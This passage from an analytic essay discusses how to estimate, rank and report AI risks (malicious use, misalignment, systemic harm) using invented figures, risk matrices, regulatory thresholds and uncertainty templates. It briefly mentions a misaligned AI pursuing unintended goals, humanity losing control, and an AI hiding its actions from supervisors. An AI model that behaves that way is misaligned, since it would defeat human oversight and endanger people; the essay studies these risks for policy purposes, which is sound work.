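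A comparison of two risks may be accurate even if the estimate of each is wrong. In the study of epidemics, specialists expected safeguards to cut the yearly risk from 1.5% to 0.4%. If they exaggerated both figures tenfold, the true values are 0.15% and 0.04%, and the safeguards still remove 73% of the risk. However, the safeguards would then prevent only a tenth as many expected deaths, so an expensive one might no longer be worth its cost. The comparison also holds only if both estimates are wrong by the same factor. Nobody can assume that when comparing fraud, where estimates can be checked against records, with loss of control, where there is nothing to check them against.

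### Where the criticism applies

The 2024 essay recommended trusting forecasting specialists over AI experts, if anyone at all, because experts in a field had done worse in past research. That advice now looks weaker, because on the tournament's resolved questions the two groups were equally accurate overall and the superforecasters were further off on AI. AI researchers may still be poor forecasters. Shendruk quotes the report on the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which acknowledges signs that its respondents "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask".

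The central criticism still holds for misalignment, where it is strongest. None of the tests described above can show whether a 0.1% or a 10% chance of permanently losing control to AI is closer to the truth. An assessor can use such estimates to find out where experts disagree, but a government shouldn't impose a costly restriction based on a survey average. It also shouldn't dismiss the risk, because an estimate of 0.01% has no better support than one of 10%.

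Malicious use is the least affected, because criminals attack often enough for assessors to backtest their models, at least for ordinary crime. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept calculations of expected harm for biological risks. They cite a 2019 report which warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, or at most $16 billion a year for eight billion people. Even ignoring the deaths, that spending would pay for itself if it prevented one loss of roughly $5 trillion every 300 years, so a government needn't know the probability precisely. Large cyberattacks are harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor find no tradition of modelling catastrophic risks in cybersecurity,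 and Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has excluded severe state-backed attacks from its cover.

How well an estimate of systemic risk can be tested depends on what it predicts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the risk of gradual damage from AI well grounded, and give the example of chatbots that send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines did. A forecaster who predicts next year's news traffic, or labour's share of output in 2030, will build up a record that others can check. But others could not judge from it whether she can tell when the decline of journalism or of workers' bargaining power becomes irreversible. Her probability for that is as hard to test as an estimate of an AI takeover.

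## Ranking the three kinds of risk and reporting the result

A ranking of risks can be right even if every estimate behind it is wrong, as long as the errors are similar. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, considers this more likely when comparing two routes for a new road than when comparing road and rail transport of dangerous goods, because analysts may estimate the road and rail risks quite differently. Malicious use, misalignment and systemic harm have even less in common, so anyone who ranks them has to show which judgements decide the order.

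### An invented comparison

The following comparison covers five years and uses only invented figures. Readers disagree about how bad the systemic loss would be, so that loss appears with two severity weights.

| | Chance (range) | Harm if it happens | Expected harm (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 5% (2–10%) | 100,000 deaths | 5,000 deaths (2,000 to 10,000) |
| Misalignment | 0.1% (0.001–5%) | 1 billion deaths | 1 million deaths (10,000 to 50 million) |
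| Systemic harm, low weight | 30% | As bad as 10,000 deaths | As bad as 3,000 deaths |
| Systemic harm, high weight | 30% | As bad as 1 million deaths | As bad as 300,000 deaths |

These figures support four different orders:

| Ranked by | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Systemic harm | Malicious use | Misalignment |
| Expected harm, low weight | Misalignment | Malicious use | Systemic harm |
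| Expected harm, high weight | Misalignment | Systemic harm | Malicious use |
| Expected harm, high weight, misalignment at 0.001% | Systemic harm | Misalignment | Malicious use |

Whether systemic harm ranks above malicious use depends on a value judgement that can't be made by forecasting. Systemic harm has the higher expected harm if the loss is as bad as more than about 17,000 deaths (5,000 divided by 0.3). Whether systemic harm ranks above misalignment depends on both a value judgement and a probability. Even with the high weight, systemic harm comes first only if the chance of a misalignment disaster is below 0.03%.

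Malicious use never overtakes misalignment in expected harm. They tie at 10,000 deaths when malicious use is at the top of its range and misalignment is at the bottom. This result depends on the assumption that a misalignment disaster would kill a billion people. If it killed a million, its expected harm would be 1,000 deaths and misalignment would rank last with either weight.

The central figure for misalignment also depends on an unstated choice between the median and the mean of the experts' estimates. Suppose three of nine experts said 0.001%, three said 0.1% and three said 5%. The median is 0.1%, as in the table, but the mean is 1.7%. Using the mean raises the expected harm from 1 million deaths to 17 million.

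### Why the categories don't add up

It is tempting to add the categories together to get one figure for AI. In the MIT study, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, and 18 times 10% is 180%. If each risk had a chance of exactly 10% and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the risks were fully correlated, so that either all of them happened or none did, the probability of at least one happening would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this joint probability. They expect catastrophes to be correlated, and warn against reading their results as evidence of a high probability that at least one will happen.

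The truth probably lies between these extremes, because the risks share causes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI advances very fast, and that each of the 18 risks has a 42% chance if it does and a 2% chance otherwise. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now about 44%. To do this properly, an assessor would have to consider all 153 pairs of risks. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

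Expected harms can be added together, even when the risks are correlated, as long as no death is counted twice. With the low weight, the three expected harms in the invented comparison total about 1,008,000 deaths. Misalignment accounts for almost all of them, so readers can learn little from the total about malicious use or systemic harm.

### Red, amber and green

Many organisations avoid this arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of impact on the other. The UK's National Risk Register compares threats from pandemics to cyberattacks in this way. A matrix for the invented comparison might look like this:

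| | Under 1,000 deaths | 1,000 to 10 million | Over 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Amber | Red: systemic harm | Red |
| 1% to 10% | Green | Amber: malicious use | Red |
| Under 1% | Green | Green | Amber: misalignment |

Malicious use and misalignment are both amber, although their expected harms differ by a factor of 200. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this "range compression", and finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. The grid also ranks systemic harm above misalignment even with the low weight, which makes its expected harm less than a three-hundredth of misalignment's. Systemic harm stays in the same cell with either weight, so the matrix hides the effect of choosing between them, the judgement that readers most disagree about.

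Risk matrices do worst when the most severe harms are also the least likely, as they are in this comparison. Cox shows that they can then be worse than choosing at random. For example, a grid might rate a risk "low" if its probability is below 50% and it would cause fewer than 50 deaths, and "medium" if it exceeds one of those thresholds. A 40% chance of 35 deaths is then "low", with 14 expected deaths, while a 65% chance of 10 deaths and a 10% chance of 65 deaths are both "medium", with 6.5 expected deaths each. Dealing with the "medium" risks first would leave the largest of the three until last.

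People also fill in the grid inconsistently. An analysis by the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard, described in Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), found that about 75% of answers on a five-point scale are a 3 or a 4. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), Krisper discusses 24 such problems and would drop matrices altogether, while Cox asks only for caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind them. A matrix can reasonably illustrate results an assessor has already calculated, if she prints the numbers in the cells, but the colours are a poor basis for dividing a budget.

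### What a measure would achieve

Even a correct ranking of risks doesn't tell a funder where to spend money. For that she needs

harm prevented per dollar = expected harm × share of the risk removed / cost

Suppose she can buy one of three measures, each for $1 billion, and that they would remove the shares below. These figures are invented too.

| Measure | Share removed | Expected deaths prevented | Range |
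|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | 50% | 2,500 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Alignment research | 1% | 10,000 | 100 to 500,000 |
| Protection against systemic harm | 10% | 300 or 30,000, depending on the weight | Same |

With the high weight, protection against systemic harm is the best use of resources, even though systemic risk is less than a third the size of misalignment risk. The ranking depends as much on the share of each risk that a measure removes as on the size of the risk. If alignment research removed 0.1% of misalignment risk instead of 1%, it would prevent 1,000 deaths, and safeguards against misuse would be a better use of resources.

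The MIT study offers some evidence about these shares. Pragmatic mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophe by about 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, but by nearly 60% for competitive dynamics, so experts seem to think that the smaller risk would respond better to action. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger reductions may partly reflect higher starting estimates, but that can't explain this result, because competitive dynamics started lower. The experts did not estimate what the mitigations would cost, however.

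A funder could also pay for more research before choosing, but that research is useful only if it might change her choice. *Guideline 2.5-- Treatment of Uncertainty*, from a manual on setting priorities by risk, recommends matching the effort spent on uncertainty to the value of the information. Suppose the funder is choosing between alignment research and safeguards against misuse, and thinks that 0.001%, 0.1% and 5% are equally likely to be the true chance of a misalignment disaster. She then expects alignment research to prevent about 170,000 deaths. A study that revealed the true chance would change her choice only if it were 0.001%, in which case switching to safeguards would prevent 2,400 more deaths. Since she gives that a one in three chance, the study would prevent 800 deaths in expectation.

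A study of whether alignment research works could be more useful. If such research is equally likely to remove 2% of the risk or none of it, finding out that it removes none would let her switch and prevent 2,500 deaths. The study has an even chance of finding this, so it would prevent 1,250 deaths on average. In this example, the chance of disaster is less useful to know, even though it is by far the more uncertain figure.

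### Three ways to choose

Choosing the measure with the highest expected value uses every number available and, over many decisions, prevents the most harm for the money. This rule works well for choices within malicious use, such as which step of a ransomware attack to make harder, because assessors can check many of the estimates against records. When assessors compare all three kinds of risk, the rule tends to favour measures against whichever disaster would have the most victims, even if its probability is little more than a guess.

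Other industries set fixed limits for outcomes they regard as intolerable, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents an aircraft from continuing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

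A fixed limit can show whether a risk is acceptable even when estimates of it vary widely. For accidents with 1,000 deaths in the transport of dangerous substances, Britain's Health and Safety Commission treated a yearly chance of more than 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as acceptable. In the invented comparison, the misalignment disaster has a yearly chance of about 1 in 5,000, or 1 in 500,000 at the low end of the range. Neither would be low enough to count as acceptable under the British rule, which was set for an accident with a millionth as many deaths. A regulator who adopted that rule could therefore demand safeguards without first deciding which of the nine experts was right.

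But nobody has a formula for setting the limit. For 1,000 deaths at fixed installations and in tunnels, a Swiss authority considered even an annual risk of 1 in a billion unacceptable, a limit 100,000 times stricter than the British one. Limits also depend on how broadly a regulator defines a risk. The US space industry once had three limits of 30 in a million for different dangers during a launch, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million. If an AI developer could divide a 5% risk into ten risks of 0.5%, each would fall below a 1% limit. And a limit doesn't help a funder choose between risks that all exceed it.

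The remaining approach is to look for a choice that holds up across many assumptions. One version is to choose the measure with the best worst case. In the table of measures, that is safeguards against misuse, which prevent at least 1,000 deaths. Another version is to minimise regret, the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best alternative would have achieved. This favours alignment research, which could prevent at most about 30,000 fewer deaths than the best alternative, compared with about 500,000 fewer for either of the other measures. A funder who wants a robust choice must still decide whether she most wants to avoid a bad worst case or a large regret.

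She can sometimes avoid this dilemma by choosing a measure that reduces several risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single AI model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so securing or monitoring the model may reduce all three risks. The same measure may also come out best in different risk models, even when their estimates of the damage differ. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals.

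These approaches can work together. Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for everything else. Such guarantees are hard to give for AI because current models are opaque. Fixed limits make most sense when a regulator decides whether a developer may release a model, while expected value is most useful when a funder compares measures against the same kind of risk. A funder dividing a budget between the three kinds of risk should prefer measures that remain good choices across the range of weights and probabilities.

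### What the rules require

Lawmakers have so far asked for assessments without setting a limit on acceptable risk. The EU's Code of Practice commits the developers who sign it to model and estimate systemic risks, as EU law defines them. Its Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues note, the Code doesn't define that term. A developer could comply by producing either a ransomware-style calculation or a diagram of causes, and a regulator could not easily compare the results.

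California's SB 53 is more precise about harm. According to Jackson and colleagues, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and it requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety measures tied to that threshold. A 5% chance of 100,000 deaths and a 0.001% chance of a billion deaths both exceed the threshold for harm, but the law doesn't define "could plausibly" as a numerical probability that could be used to decide whether either is too likely. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and to report critical incidents.

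Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "intolerable". They may define these thresholds by what a model can do, and companies mostly have. Koessler and colleagues prefer to set a risk threshold first, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, and then derive a capability threshold from it. The study of epidemics shows how this could work. Suppose a regulator allowed AI to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Specialists expected an increase of 1.2 points once AI matched a top team of virologists, but only 0.1 points with safeguards. Matching the virologists would then be the capability threshold, and a developer whose model reached it would need to have the safeguards in place.

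Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A limit also allows regulators to treat cyberattacks and biological weapons equally strictly. But it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving outside assessors only one step of the scenario each. This makes the overall estimate harder to manipulate, but the assessors can't account for how success at one step makes success at the next more likely.

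Because estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, but it wouldn't automatically have to stop. This is sensible. Abrahamsson calls comparing a risk estimate with a limit "a fairly arbitrary exercise" when nobody describes the uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues also warn that models covering only selected scenarios tend to give a lower bound on the total risk. Such a model may be good enough for choosing between safeguards, but it can't show that the total risk is below a limit.

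Even these proposals leave several things undefined. A threshold for added risk needs a baseline, and nobody has settled whether that is a world without AI, a world with today's models or one that also includes competitors' next releases. If each company counts its competitors' future models in the baseline, they can all add danger while claiming to add almost none. Regulators also have to decide how long after release a harm still counts. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit business planning, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, because most of the people at risk are outside the companies.

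### How to report the result

The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell described six levels of detail for reporting uncertain risks in 1996. Here they are with the invented figures for misalignment:

| Level | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| 0. Hazard | An AI system could cause mass deaths by pursuing unintended goals |
| 1. Worst case | 1 billion deaths |
| 2. Plausible upper bound | A 5% chance of 1 billion deaths |
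| 3. Best estimate | A 0.1% chance of 1 billion deaths |
| 4. One risk curve | The chance of exceeding each number of deaths |
| 5. Family of risk curves | A separate curve for each expert or model |

The lower levels are enough for some decisions. If a safeguard costs almost nothing, a plausible worst case may justify it. A regulator who considers an expensive restriction needs at least a curve, because a single severity can hide most of the expected harm. These invented curves for malicious use all fit the earlier estimate of 5%, with a range of 2% to 10%, for an attack with at least 100,000 deaths:

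| Chance within five years of at least | 1,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths | 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least worried expert | 5% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Middle expert | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Most worried expert | 20% | 10% | 1% |

The middle curve implies at least 14,950 expected deaths, about three times the 5,000 in the first table. Two-thirds of those 14,950 deaths come from the 0.1% chance of an attack that kills 10 million people. The experts disagree by a factor of 100 about such an attack, far more than about smaller ones, and only a family of curves shows this.

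Even a one-line summary should give a range. According to the US National Academies, the Office of Management and Budget asked in 2006 for a range of plausible estimates, including a central or expected one, whenever possible. Paté-Cornell, in *Uncertainties, intelligence, and risk management*, advises against presenting the most likely hypothesis as if it were certain. In the invented comparison, the most likely outcome for misalignment is that no disaster happens, but a summary that reported only this outcome would omit the chance of disaster, which is the reason for the assessment.

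Eight to Late cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Por, who found that people interpret words such as "unlikely" very differently even when they have guidelines on what the words mean. An assessor should always print the number beside the word, as in "very unlikely (0.1% to 1%)". Ordinary scales are also too coarse for catastrophes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls anything below 1% "exceptionally unlikely", which covers both 0.1% and 0.001%. A scale for AI needs several bands below 1%, each covering probabilities ten times smaller than the last, so that readers can tell how much has changed when a developer moves a model from "very low" to "low".

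*Treatment of Uncertainty in Risk Based Regulations and Standards for Risk Analysis* describes official guidance that asks assessors to discuss how their inputs are correlated, to justify the distributions they chose and to give simple point estimates alongside the full results. Readers should also learn how far other plausible assumptions would change the conclusions. Most of this fits into a short template, filled in here for the invented misalignment risk:

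| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system that pursues unintended goals causes 1 billion deaths between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031 |
| Estimate and range | Median 0.1%, mean 1.7%, range 0.001% to 5% |
| Weights | All deaths count equally; the systemic loss counts as 10,000 or 1 million deaths |
| Effect on the ranking | First by expected harm, unless the systemic loss counts as 1 million deaths and the chance of this event is below 0.03% |
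| Overlap | Includes disasters that a race between developers made more likely; the systemic estimate leaves them out |
| Sources of judgement | Nine experts in two private rounds; no observed frequency |
| Dissent | Three experts at 5% expect control to fail as systems improve; three at 0.001% expect developers to notice problems in time |
| What would change the estimate | Up: an AI system hides its actions from its supervisors outside a test. Down: controls hold for several years as models become more capable |
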